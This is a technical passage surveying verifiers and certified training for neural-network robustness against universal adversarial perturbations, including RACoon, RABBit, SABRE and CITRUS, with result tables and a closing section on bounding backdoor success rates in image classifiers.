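In the main experiments, RACoon took 2.0 to 7.6 seconds per batch of 20 MNIST images, compared with 0.9 to 2.7 seconds for the method with fixed slopes. For batches of 10 CIFAR-10 images, RACoon took 5.6 to 11.9 seconds and the fixed-slope method took 1.6 to 3.5 seconds. ConvBig took the longest on both data sets. Banerjee and Singh note that the neural network verification competition allowed 200 seconds for a single input on similar networks.

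RACoon was faster than the older method, which uses fixed slopes, on some larger batches. On the ordinarily trained MNIST network, it processed 50 images in 4.2 seconds, less than a seventh of the older method's time. On the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, it processed 25 images in 19.4 seconds, about a fifth of the older method's time. Much of the speedup comes from leaving out images that already have a per-sample certificate, which the older method could also do. In the CIFAR-10 run, joint refinement took 4.5 seconds and the integer program took most of the rest.

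## Splitting the problem into cases

Better slopes can't remove all the error from enclosing an undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If the constant in the correct class's score is 0.15, the two-neuron network from the first section classifies its input safely, but no slope gives a certificate. A verifier can complete the proof by treating a neuron's "on" and "off" states as separate cases. RABBit (Suresh et al., 2024) does this for several inputs under a shared perturbation.

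### Branch and bound for one input

Branch and bound starts with a bound for the whole problem. If that bound is too low, it splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each of them. In the two-neuron network, the margin is

m = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 0.15, with z₁ = 0.1 + δ₁ + δ₂ and z₂ = δ₁ − δ₂,

where δ₁ and δ₂ lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Splitting on z₂ gives two subproblems. If z₂ ≤ 0, then ReLU(z₂) = 0 and the margin is at least 0.15. If z₂ ≥ 0, then ReLU(z₂) = δ₁ − δ₂, and the lower line with slope 1 for the other neuron gives

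m ≥ (0.1 + δ₁ + δ₂) − (δ₁ − δ₂) + 0.15 = 0.25 + 2δ₂ ≥ 0.05.

Every δ in the ball belongs to one of the two cases, so a single split is enough to certify the input. If one of the bounds had stayed below zero, the verifier would have split the other neuron within that case. The search ends when every case has a positive bound, when the verifier finds a δ that causes an error, or when time runs out.

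A case covers only part of the ball, so its bound can be tighter. Suppose the linear bound is 0.2 + δ with |δ| ≤ 1, and the case is z ≥ 0 for a neuron with z = δ. The minimum over the whole ball is −0.8. Subtracting βz for some β ≥ 0 can only lower the bound where z ≥ 0, so the new bound is still valid in this case. With β = 1 it becomes the constant 0.2, which is the minimum of 0.2 + δ in this case. The per-sample verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the multipliers β together with the slopes α. It ranks first among seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

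Since n undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, the order of splitting matters. A common heuristic, BaBSR, estimates how much splitting each neuron would raise the final bound, and the verifier splits the neurons with the highest estimates first.

### Sharing the budget among several inputs

In a proof that no single δ breaks n inputs, each case must describe all n runs of the network together. With two inputs, splitting one neuron in each run gives four combinations. In general, s cases per run give sⁿ subproblems, so a verifier with time for m subproblems can use only about m^(1/n) cases per run. It could use m/n if it split each run separately.

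For example, take four inputs and a budget of 4,096 subproblems. Joint splitting allows 8 cases per run, which is three split neurons in each. Separate splitting allows 1,024 cases per run, or ten split neurons. (This comparison treats all subproblems as equally expensive, although a joint subproblem involves four runs.)

Separate splitting goes much deeper into each run, but each of its cases covers only one input. Suresh and colleagues therefore developed one procedure of each kind, which they call strong bounding and strong branching.

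### Strong bounding

Strong bounding takes a small set of inputs and tries to prove that no perturbation breaks all of them. It builds a product network with one copy of the original for each input, scores the undecided neurons in all the copies, and splits those with the highest scores. In every subproblem it maximises RACoon's joint formula,

Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ − ε‖Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ‖₁,

except that the coefficients aᵢ and constants bᵢ now depend on the multipliers β as well as the slopes α. If the result is positive in every subproblem, no perturbation in the ball breaks all the inputs in the set. As in RACoon, the gradient ascent doesn't need to find the best parameters.

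A pair of inputs shows what the splits add. Let δ be a single number between −1 and 1, and let the margins be

m₁(δ) = 0.3 − ReLU(δ) and m₂(δ) = 0.3 + δ.

The first input fails when δ ≥ 0.3 and the second when δ ≤ −0.3, so no δ makes both fail. The upper line for the ReLU is 0.5(δ + 1), which gives m₁ ≥ −0.2 − 0.5δ. At δ = −0.35, both this bound and m₂ are negative. The upper line has no adjustable slope, so joint refinement can't tighten the bound, and the best value of RACoon's formula is about −0.03.

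One split, at δ = 0, is enough. When δ ≤ 0, m₁ is the constant 0.3, and putting all the weight on the first input gives 0.3. When δ ≥ 0, m₁ is 0.3 − δ, and with equal weights the two slopes cancel, which again gives 0.3. Each subproblem has its own weights, and no single choice of weights works for the unsplit problem.

### Strong branching

Strong branching does the joint analysis only once, at the start. RACoon computes linear bounds that suit particular sets of inputs, and RABBit keeps a few of their coefficient vectors for each input. RABBit then splits the neurons of each run separately and uses the splits only to raise the constants of these bounds.

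Let a be one of the stored coefficient vectors. The best constant that can go with it is the minimum of m(δ) − a·δ over the ball. In each subproblem, the verifier has a linear bound a′·δ + b′ on the margin, so this difference is at least

b′ − ε‖a′ − a‖₁.

After improving a′ and b′ by gradient ascent, the verifier takes the lowest value over all subproblems as the new constant. For example, if splitting raises the constant in the bound 0.5δ − 0.2 to −0.05, the bound becomes 0.5δ − 0.05. Even a thousand subproblems produce only one linear bound, which keeps the later integer program small.

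The drawback is that a single line can't follow a bend in the margin. In the pair above, the line −0.2 − 0.5δ touches m₁ at both ends of the interval, so its constant can't increase. Any other line below m₁ lies on or below this one, so strong branching can't certify the pair no matter how many neurons it splits. Strong branching has the advantage when a proof needs many splits in each run.

### Combining the results

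RABBit first runs RACoon, which removes the inputs that already have a per-sample certificate. RABBit then applies strong branching to the remaining inputs that are closest to being certified, up to 10 for CIFAR-10 and 24 for MNIST, and removes any that this certifies outright. Finally, it applies strong bounding to sets of the inputs still left until the time limit, starting with the sets for which RACoon came closest to a proof.

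Both kinds of result enter one integer program like RACoon's, in which qᵢ is 1 if input i counts as correct and 0 otherwise. The improved linear bounds from strong branching enter as before. When strong bounding has proved that no perturbation breaks all inputs in a set S, the program gains the constraint

Σ_{i∈S} qᵢ ≥ 1.

For example, if strong bounding succeeds on every pair among three inputs, then q₁ + q₂, q₁ + q₃ and q₂ + q₃ must each be at least 1. At most one of the three variables can be 0, so at least two of the inputs are classified correctly under any shared perturbation, even if each input can be broken individually.

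Knowing exactly which sets of inputs a single perturbation can make fail together would determine the worst-case accuracy, because the most damaging perturbation breaks the largest such set. But 50 inputs have more than 10¹⁵ non-empty subsets, and deciding even one may take an exponential number of splits. RABBit is sound but incomplete.

### What splitting adds

Suresh and colleagues tested RABBit on nine networks. Eight are versions of ConvSmall, with about 80,000 parameters each, and the ninth is ConvBig for CIFAR-10. Some of the networks were trained with SABR or CITRUS, methods that make networks easier to certify. For each network, they used ten batches of 50 images and gave every verifier up to 50 minutes per batch, an average of one minute per image. They limited each integer program to 10 minutes.

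In the table, "best per-sample" is the highest result among five per-sample verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and GCP-CROWN, all of which split neurons. "Fixed slopes" is the method of Zeng and colleagues. The first two columns of figures are per-sample certified accuracies and the last three are shared-perturbation certified accuracies, all in percent.

| Network, training and radius | α,β-CROWN | Best per-sample | Fixed slopes | RACoon | RABBit |
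|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| ConvSmall, ordinary, 1/255 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| ConvSmall, DiffAI, 5/255 | 53.8 | 55.0 | 50.4 | 51.6 | 59.8 |
| ConvSmall, SABR, 2/255 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 84.0 |
| ConvSmall, CITRUS, 2/255 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 77.0 | 78.8 | 83.6 |
| ConvBig, DiffAI, 2/255 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 53.2 | 54.8 | 63.0 |
| **MNIST** | | | | | |
| ConvSmall, ordinary, 0.07 | 83.6 | 84.2 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 84.8 |
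| ConvSmall, DiffAI, 0.13 | 76.6 | 77.0 | 57.2 | 58.4 | 80.0 |
| ConvSmall, SABR, 0.15 | 50.4 | 60.2 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| ConvSmall, CITRUS, 0.15 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 74.6 |

RABBit averages 15.6 points above RACoon, but most of that gain comes from splitting neurons, which per-sample verifiers already do. α,β-CROWN, one such verifier, beats RACoon on all nine networks even though it ignores the shared perturbation. RABBit's average lead is 4.4 points over α,β-CROWN and 2.9 points over the best per-sample verifier for each network. On the SABR-trained MNIST network, switching from α,β-CROWN to GCP-CROWN adds 9.8 points, three times as much as then switching from GCP-CROWN to RABBit.

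These figures cover only images that the network classifies correctly without a perturbation. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network classifies 62.9% of clean images correctly, so its figure of 65.4% corresponds to about 41% of all images.

Strong bounding and strong branching, each used alone, perform within 0.8 points of each other. RABBit exceeds the better of the two by 0.2 to 1.6 points.

RABBit's lead over α,β-CROWN doesn't depend on the 50-minute limit. Suresh and colleagues tracked certified accuracy over time on three small CIFAR-10 networks, starting both verifiers from the same α-CROWN results, and RABBit was ahead at every recorded time. RACoon finishes within seconds on networks of this kind and can't use the remaining time, so the table compares methods with very different running times.

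On batches of five images, RABBit certified 3 to 16 percentage points more than RaVeN on each of five networks. The largest gain was on the DiffAI-trained MNIST network, where RABBit certified 82% and RaVeN certified 66%. RACoon was up to 3 points below RaVeN in these tests, so its faster method loses some precision.

### SABRE and splitting on differences

RABBit splits on the sign of a neuron's value in one run, while SABRE, the verifier of Fukuda and colleagues, splits on the sign of the difference between a neuron's values in two runs. SABRE addresses global robustness, which concerns the outputs for any two nearby inputs. It does not address universal perturbations.

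Suppose a neuron receives z in one run and z′ in the other, and the difference d = z − z′ lies between −0.4 and 0.4. At d = 0.2, RaVeN's two lines allow ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′) to be anything from −0.1 to 0.3. In the case d ≥ 0, the output difference must lie between 0 and d, so the range at d = 0.2 shrinks to 0 to 0.2. SABRE is incomplete even if it splits every difference, because the output difference also depends on whether the neuron is on in each run.

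Fukuda and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a tiny network. Splitting on a neuron's value in one run bounds the difference between the two runs' outputs to [−0.15, 0.15]. Splitting on the difference between that neuron's values in the two runs narrows the range by about 28%, to [−0.067, 0.15].

The tests of SABRE covered 817 problems involving an aircraft collision-avoidance system, handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons. RaVeN solved 115 of the problems without splitting, and SABRE solved another 204. A version that splits single neurons, modelled on RABBit's approach, solved 93 more than RaVeN. When SABRE chose at random which differences to split, it solved only 116 more than RaVeN, which suggests that much of its gain comes from its selection rule.

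The exception was CIFAR-10, where splitting single neurons solved 28 additional problems and SABRE solved 23. Single-neuron splitting solved more problems when the two inputs could differ by at most 1/256 (16 against 5), but fewer at 3/256 (4 against 8). Fukuda and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 network has many more undecided neurons, so each split on a difference brings only a small local improvement.

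It isn't clear how much SABRE's approach would help with universal perturbations. Under a shared δ, the differences between two runs are fixed before the first ReLU layer, so there is nothing to split there. Splitting could help in deeper layers, but a batch of 50 images has 1,225 pairs of runs to consider. A tight bound on the difference between two outputs also doesn't by itself show that either label is correct.

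### How large the networks and batches can be

The largest batch and the largest network come from different experiments. Zeng and colleagues certified 1,000 MNIST images together on a network with two convolutional layers, using fixed slopes and no splitting. The largest published batches with joint refinement or splitting have 50 images.

The largest network with a shared-perturbation certificate appears to be CNN7, a convolutional network that Xu and Singh certified with RACoon. Its layer sizes imply about 17 million parameters and 230,000 ReLUs for CIFAR-10, compared with 2.5 million parameters for ConvBig. They also certified a version for TinyImageNet, a data set of small colour images from 200 classes. They could certify networks this large because they had trained them to be certifiable and verified the images in groups of only five. Averaging over such small groups gives a valid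 but low bound for the whole test set.

Even so, verification took about 11 hours for the CIFAR-10 test set (about 20 seconds per group) and 18 hours for TinyImageNet. RABBit would need almost a week for 10,000 images if it used its full allowance of one minute per image.

An earlier anonymous draft of the RABBit paper also has results for a residual network, ResNet-2B, on batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images at radius 1/255. RABBit certified 57.0% and α,β-CROWN 56.0%. The published version leaves this network out.

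Several factors make verification harder. A larger network takes longer to bound, and a larger radius leaves more neurons undecided, each of which can double the number of cases. More inputs mean more sets to choose from and more integer variables. More classes multiply the combinations of wrong labels that the inputs can receive together. Banerjee and Singh, as well as Suresh and colleagues, state that deterministic verifiers do not scale to networks trained on ImageNet, so these verifiers cannot handle the ResNet-50 and VGG networks that universal perturbations are known to fool.

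Verifiers from 2025 and 2026 do not seem to have changed these limits. Fukuda and colleagues (2026) name RABBit as the only earlier relational verifier they know of that uses branch and bound, and their own experiments concern a different property.

The annual competition is designed mainly around single runs. Kaulen and colleagues define a test problem as one network, one property and one time limit, and give the robustness of a single MNIST image as an example. The CIFAR-100 benchmark of the 2026 competition also has one image per problem. A k-UAP problem could be written in the competition's format by building a network that takes δ as its input and returns the scores for all k images. But the format describes a violation as a list of alternatives, each a set of conditions that must hold together. With ten classes, expressing the claim that no δ breaks all k images would require 9ᵏ alternatives,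 or 59,049 for five images.

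## Training networks to be certifiable against a shared perturbation

How much a verifier can prove about a network depends heavily on the network's training. Zeng and colleagues compared defences and found that only training on provable bounds gave high certified accuracy. Such training had always targeted perturbations chosen separately for each input until Xu and Singh presented CITRUS at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024. CITRUS trains a network to be certifiable against shared perturbations and aims to lose less accuracy on clean images than earlier methods.

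### Minimising a provable bound on the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an input. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. Written with the margins m_j, it is

L = ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(−m_j)),

which falls as the margins grow. For robustness, one would like to minimise the highest loss that any δ in the ball can cause, but computing that maximum is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at a δ found by an attack, which may be lower than the maximum. Certified training puts proven lower bounds on the margins into the formula, and the result can never be lower than the maximum.

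Most current methods get these bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP). Suppose the inputs of a layer lie in a box with centre μ and half-width r, and the layer computes Wx + c. Its outputs then lie in a box with

centre Wμ + c and half-width |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is applied to the two ends of each interval, and the procedure moves on to the next layer.

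For the two-neuron network of the first section at ε = 0.1, z₁ lies between −0.1 and 0.3 and z₂ between −0.2 and 0.2. The ReLUs turn these intervals into 0 to 0.3 and 0 to 0.2, so IBP gives a lower bound of 0 − 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.05 on the margin. The true minimum is 0.15. The IBP bound is lower because it combines the lowest z₁, which needs δ₁ = −0.1, with the highest z₂, which needs δ₁ = 0.1, and no single perturbation gives both. The loss is 0.53 on the clean input, 0.62 under the worst perturbation and 0.67 with the IBP bound.

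Despite these loose bounds, training with IBP gives better results than training with tighter linear bounds. According to earlier work cited in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), this is because tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

### The price in clean accuracy

The IBP loss penalises wide intervals, including the part of their width that no real perturbation can produce. Training narrows the intervals by making the network less sensitive to its input in general, which also makes similar classes harder to tell apart.

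De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compared an adversarially trained network with a certifiably trained one of the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the adversarially trained network correctly classified 78.16% of clean images and 41.62% under a strong per-sample attack, but a verifier that splits neurons into cases could not certify it on any of the first 500 test images. The verifier certified the other network, whose clean accuracy was only 55.13%, on 35.8% of the same images. At 2/255, clean accuracy fell less with certified training, from 88.23% to 81.55%.

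Newer methods reduce this loss of accuracy by combining adversarial training with IBP training. SABR runs an attack on each input and applies IBP only to a small box of half-width τ < ε around the perturbation it finds. MTL-IBP minimises α times the IBP loss plus (1 − α) times the loss under attack. Even a small α can be enough to train a certifiable network. When Melis and colleagues lowered the IBP weight in a similar loss from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

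The two mixed losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, but the certificates remain valid because a separate verifier issues them for the trained network.

### Worst loss per input and worst loss per perturbation

Writing E for the average over inputs, the two training problems are

per-sample: choose the weights that minimise E[ max_δ L(x + δ) ],

shared: choose the weights that minimise max_δ E[ L(x + δ) ].

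The earlier two-input example, with margins 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ and |δ| ≤ 1, shows the difference. In the per-sample problem, each input gets its own worst-case δ, so both margins fall to −0.5 and the average loss is 0.97. A shared δ = 1 gives margins of 1.5 and −0.5 and an average loss of 0.59, the highest average any shared δ can cause. Per-sample training would raise both margins at once, although a single δ can never lower both.

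In a network with limited capacity, this extra protection comes at the expense of clean accuracy.

### Bounds from k-common perturbations

Because the shared maximum can't be split by input, Xu and Singh bound it using k-common perturbations, the ones that break at least k inputs. Let

W(k) = E[ max L(x + δ) over all k-common δ in the ball ].

Let δ* be the shared perturbation with the highest average loss, and let k* be the number of inputs that fail under it. Their Theorem 1 says

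max_δ E[ L(x + δ) ] ≤ W(k*) ≤ W(k* − 1) ≤ … ≤ W(1).

The leftmost inequality holds because δ* is itself k*-common, so the maximum for each input is at least that input's loss at δ*. The others hold because every k-common perturbation is also (k − 1)-common, so lowering k can only enlarge the set of perturbations over which each maximum is taken.

The three inputs from the earlier example have margins 0.5 + δ, 0.5 − δ and 0.8 − δ. The worst shared perturbation is δ = 1, where the last two inputs fail and the average loss is 0.658, so k* = 2. The 2-common perturbations are those with δ ≥ 0.8. Within that range, the loss of x₁ is highest at δ = 0.8, where its margin is 1.3, and the losses of the other two are highest at δ = 1. This gives W(2) = 0.671. For k = 1, δ = −1 is also allowed, and the higher loss of x₁ there raises the bound to W(1) = 0.915. For k = 3 there is no bound, because no perturbation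 makes all three inputs fail.

### Training on the other inputs' perturbations

Since k* is unknown in practice, CITRUS uses k = 2, the smallest value that differs from ordinary certified training. Finding all the 2-common perturbations would still require intersecting failure sets, so CITRUS uses a larger set that is easier to approximate. Theorem 2 of the paper justifies this by showing that, for an input x₀ in a batch, the highest loss over the 2-common perturbations is at most the highest loss over the perturbations that make the network misclassify at least one of the other inputs.

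The published proof distinguishes two cases and assumes that harmful perturbations always have a higher loss than harmless ones. Neither the distinction nor the assumption is necessary, because a perturbation that breaks two inputs must break at least one besides x₀. In the three-input example, this larger set raises the bound from 0.671 to 0.695, still far below the 0.915 for k = 1. The perturbation δ = −1, which breaks only x₁, no longer counts against x₁.

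The actual loss approximates this set with small boxes, as SABR does. For each batch, CITRUS

1. runs an attack on every input xⱼ to find a harmful perturbation vⱼ, with every coordinate at most ε − τ in size,
2. adds vⱼ to every other input xᵢ in the batch,
3. computes the IBP loss for a box of half-width τ around each xᵢ + vⱼ, and
4. adds up these losses and updates the weights.

With the three inputs and τ = 0.2, the attacks find v₁ = −0.8 and v₂ = v₃ = 0.8. The boxes for x₁ run from δ = 0.6 to 1, where the margin of x₁ is at least 1.1, so x₁ adds little to the loss. x₂ and x₃ each receive the other's perturbation, and in those boxes their margins fall to −0.5 and −0.2. Training therefore concentrates on x₂ and x₃, which can both be misclassified under a single perturbation.

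Xu and Singh trained CITRUS with batches of five, so each input had four boxes. CITRUS took four to five times as long to train on CIFAR-10 as SABR, which uses one box per input, and needed up to about 20 hours on one graphics card. Training on TinyImageNet took about 60 hours.

### Why a low training loss is not a certificate

The most obvious gap in the argument is that the boxes are small. In the example, they cover no δ between −0.6 and 0.6. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so even a box of half-width 0.9ε fills less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the ball. The attack may also miss the part of an input's failure set that overlaps with the failure sets of the other inputs.

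Using k = 2 also assumes that k*, the number of inputs the worst shared perturbation breaks, is at least 2. Xu and Singh argue that certified training always leaves some inputs breakable, but this only supports k* ≥ 1. They add that if k* is 1, there is probably no perturbation that harms several inputs, and training has succeeded.

Over a whole data set, the assumption is almost certainly true, but setting k = 2 gains almost nothing. A network with a clean accuracy of 63% misclassifies thousands of test images before any perturbation, so practically every δ in the ball is 2-common and W(2) is about as large as the per-sample loss. The restriction only matters in a small batch, where many perturbations break at most one input. But a batch of five provides little evidence about which perturbations are harmful across the whole population, even though each image is grouped with different images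 as training goes on.

Theorem 1 is therefore better read as motivation for CITRUS than as a guarantee about networks trained with it. The certificates come from RACoon, Banerjee and Singh's verifier, which Xu and Singh ran on sets of five test images.

### Results

Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy under a shared perturbation, both in percent. TAPS, one of the earlier methods, applies IBP to the first part of the network and adversarial training to the rest.

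| Data set and radius | IBP | SABR | TAPS | CITRUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.84 / 98.12 | 99.23 / 98.37 | 99.19 / 98.65 | 99.27 / 98.41 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.67 / 94.76 | 98.75 / 95.37 | 98.53 / 95.24 | 99.04 / 95.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.84 / 59.41 | 79.24 / 65.38 | 79.76 / 66.62 | 83.45 / 66.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.94 / 39.05 | 52.38 / 41.57 | 52.82 / 40.90 | 63.12 / 39.88 |
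| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.92 / 18.50 | 28.85 / 21.53 | 28.98 / 24.71 | 35.62 / 26.27 |

CITRUS mainly improves clean accuracy, where it leads in every row. Its largest lead over the best earlier method is 10.3 points, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but SABR and TAPS both have higher certified accuracy in that row. CITRUS has the highest certified accuracy in three of the five rows, by 0.24, 0.36 and 1.56 points.

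The two smaller leads could be due to chance. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) trained networks with several methods of this kind, using three random seeds for each, and found standard deviations of up to half a point. Xu and Singh report one figure per setting, with no measure of spread.

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255, networks trained against attacks had higher clean accuracy than networks trained with CITRUS, but much lower certified accuracy against a shared perturbation. Universal adversarial training reached 94.28% clean accuracy and 0.87% certified accuracy. A variant with a separate perturbation for each class reached 94.91% and 1.51%, and ordinary adversarial training reached 87.25% and 0%. CITRUS reached 63.12% and 39.88%.

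The paper's introduction gives this last comparison as 35.62% against 1.51%, but the first figure is 39.88% in the results table. CITRUS's clean accuracy on TinyImageNet is 35.62%, so the introduction's figure probably comes from the wrong row.

The verifier's bounds are loose on networks trained only against attacks, so the 1.51% doesn't mean that a universal perturbation can break nearly every image. In this comparison, CITRUS lowers clean accuracy by about 32 points but provides a guarantee that covers 40% of images. Mummadi and colleagues had earlier examined the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to universal perturbations in adversarial training, but without certificates.

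### Putting an input's own perturbation back

To test the central idea, Xu and Singh trained another CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 in which each input also received a box around its own perturbation. Clean accuracy fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, while certified accuracy rose only from 39.88% to 40.06%. The results were close to SABR's because the loss from an input's own box was much larger than the loss from all the other boxes together.

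Two further experiments varied the box size τ and the batch size. Increasing τ from 0.3ε to 0.9ε tended to lower clean accuracy and raise certified accuracy. Increasing the batch size from two to ten had the same effect, although certified accuracy soon levelled off. This fits the point about small batches, since each added input brings more perturbations that the others must withstand.

### Newer per-sample methods

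Certified training in 2026 still targets per-sample robustness. Kaulen and colleagues searched systematically for better settings of existing methods, including SABR and MTL-IBP. De Palma's CC-Dist trains a certifiable network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the certifiable network to imitate the adversarially trained network's class probabilities on attacked images.

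All three papers report per-sample certified accuracy. If a newer network's per-sample figure is above CITRUS's shared-perturbation figure, the newer network also has the stronger proven guarantee against a shared perturbation. A lower per-sample figure doesn't show that the newer network is weaker, because a joint analysis could prove a higher accuracy for it. The table again lists clean accuracy first, followed by certified accuracy, which is against a shared perturbation for CITRUS and per-sample for the others.

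| Data set and radius | CITRUS | MTL-IBP, retuned | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.27 / 98.41 | – | – | 99.25 / 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.04 / 95.61 | 98.66 / 93.73 | – | 98.85 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.45 / 66.98 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 63.12 / 39.88 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.62 / 26.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

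On TinyImageNet, all three newer methods have overtaken CITRUS on both clean and certified accuracy. Their certified figures benefit from verifiers that split neurons into cases, which RACoon does not do, but the verifier does not affect clean accuracy. MTL-IBP was already close to CITRUS in 2024, with reported accuracies of 37.56% clean and 26.09% per-sample certified, but Xu and Singh did not include it in their comparison.

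On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CITRUS never had the highest certified accuracy. SortNet, whose outputs can change by no more than its inputs do, reaches a per-sample certified accuracy of 40.39% according to Melis and colleagues, which is also higher than CITRUS's. Per-sample methods for ReLU networks have made little progress at this radius. After Kaulen and colleagues retuned it, plain IBP reached a certified accuracy of 35.35%, slightly higher than MTL-IBP's.

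At 2/255, CITRUS still leads in the published figures, but a joint analysis of the newer networks might reverse the order in certified accuracy. The published SABR network has a per-sample certified accuracy of 62.84%, and Xu and Singh certified 65.38% under a shared perturbation for what appears to be the same network, a gain of 2.5 points. An equal gain would put AD-CERT at about 67.6%, just above CITRUS. This is an estimate, because none of the three 2026 papers reports a shared-perturbation figure.

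The lead of CITRUS in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has also shrunk. The retuned SABR reaches 81.96% at 2/255 and 56.06% at 8/255, which leaves CITRUS ahead by 1.5 and 7.1 points. Some of the original lead therefore came from poorly tuned competitors. (Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as is common in this field, and showed that this inflates results.)

Even the 7.1 points may not be a pure gain. Most of these methods can trade certified accuracy for clean accuracy, so Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing single settings is misleading and recommend comparing the whole range of trade-offs each method can reach. A fair test of CITRUS would do this with a shared-perturbation verifier and check whether SABR with smaller boxes reaches 63% clean accuracy at 8/255 with as many certified images as CITRUS.

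## Testing the certificate on backdoored networks

All the networks in the experiments so far were trained without tampering. A user can also apply a shared-perturbation certificate to a network from an untrusted source. The proof uses only the finished network and a labelled sample of the inputs it will receive, so the user doesn't need the training data or any knowledge of how a backdoor was inserted.

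An attacker can plant a backdoor without poisoning the training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, planted triggers by changing the code that computes the training loss, without access to the training data or the finished network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that for some training methods an attacker only has to manipulate the random numbers used in training. However the backdoor was planted, if the trigger adds the same δ to every input and changes no entry by more than ε, the certified accuracy is a lower bound on the accuracy under that trigger.

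### A bound on the success rate

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate s. This is the share of inputs from other classes that the network assigns to the attacker's target class once they carry the trigger. Every such input is an error. If a fraction π of all inputs belongs to the target class, the successes make up (1 − π)s of the population. With a certified population accuracy of A, at most 1 − A of the population can be errors, so

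s ≤ (1 − A)/(1 − π).

For the Conv-4-layer network on MNIST, Zeng and colleagues proved A = 84.73% at radius 6/255, with 90% confidence. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the data, so no additive trigger within that radius can have a success rate above 15.27/0.9, or about 17%. The same formula gives a much weaker bound on CIFAR-10, where the CITRUS network with 39.88% certified accuracy at 8/255 could contain a trigger that succeeds on 67% of the test images from other classes.

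The formula is loose because it counts every error as a success for the attacker, including errors the network makes without any trigger and errors into other wrong classes. A smaller integer program can bound the success rate for a single target class t more tightly. It leaves out the inputs of class t and, for each remaining input, keeps only the linear bound on its margin over t. If that margin is positive, the network can't output t. The program finds the δ at which the fewest of these bounds are positive, and the share of inputs without a positive bound at that δ is an upper limit on s for the batch. Ten classes require ten such programs, each with one integer variable per input instead of the ten in the full program.

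The inequality also limits what a sound verifier can certify. A trigger with success rate s reduces accuracy to at most 1 − (1 − π)s, which is 14.5% for ten equally common classes and s = 95%. No valid certified accuracy for the population can exceed this bound at any radius that contains the trigger.

### A faint trigger

Zeng and colleagues tested their certificate on two kinds of backdoor in the MNIST network Conv-small, poisoning 20% of the training data each time. One trigger was a faint blended pattern that changed each pixel by at most 5/255. As they increased the perturbation radius, the backdoored network's shared-perturbation certified accuracy dropped sharply before the radius reached 5/255. The same network trained on clean data showed no such drop. In their other experiments, clean Conv-small networks had a certified accuracy of 95.00% at a radius of 4/255 and 86.33% at 6/255.

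If the backdoor works, a sound certificate has to be low at radii of 5/255 and above. The drop at smaller radii may occur because a weaker copy of the trigger is already effective, since the ball of radius 4/255 contains the trigger at 80% of its strength. Or the linear bounds may be looser on a network that has learned to react strongly to tiny changes. Measuring the accuracy under dimmed copies of the trigger would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

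The experiment shows that a faint backdoor can visibly change the curve, at least for one small network and one trigger. Zeng and colleagues take the result as verifying that the certificate is correct, but it is the proof that establishes this. Testing a single trigger can't verify correctness, because a verifier that never certified anything would pass the same test.

### A bright patch

The other trigger was a BadNets patch of size 255/255, the full range of pixel intensities. Zeng and colleagues planted it both by training a network from scratch on poisoned data and by fine-tuning a clean one. In both cases, the backdoored network's certified accuracy looked no different from the clean network's. The certificate was still sound, but it gave no information about the backdoor.

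Better bounds would not help at a radius of 255/255, because the ball contains the perturbation that adds 255 levels to every pixel. Clipping the result to the valid range makes every image completely white, so the network gives them all the same label. Its accuracy is then the share of images in that class, about 10% on MNIST, with or without a backdoor.

At a small radius such as 4/255, a certified accuracy of 95% doesn't rule out a bright patch that controls the network completely. The ball of this radius contains only a dimmed version of the patch, which changes each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255, and the network may not react to it.

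### Low certificates without a backdoor

Clean networks can have low certified accuracy too. For example, the ordinarily trained Conv-big network has 0% at 8/255. To treat low certified accuracy as a sign of a backdoor, a defender would need a clean network with the same architecture and training to compare against, and someone who has downloaded a single network rarely has one.

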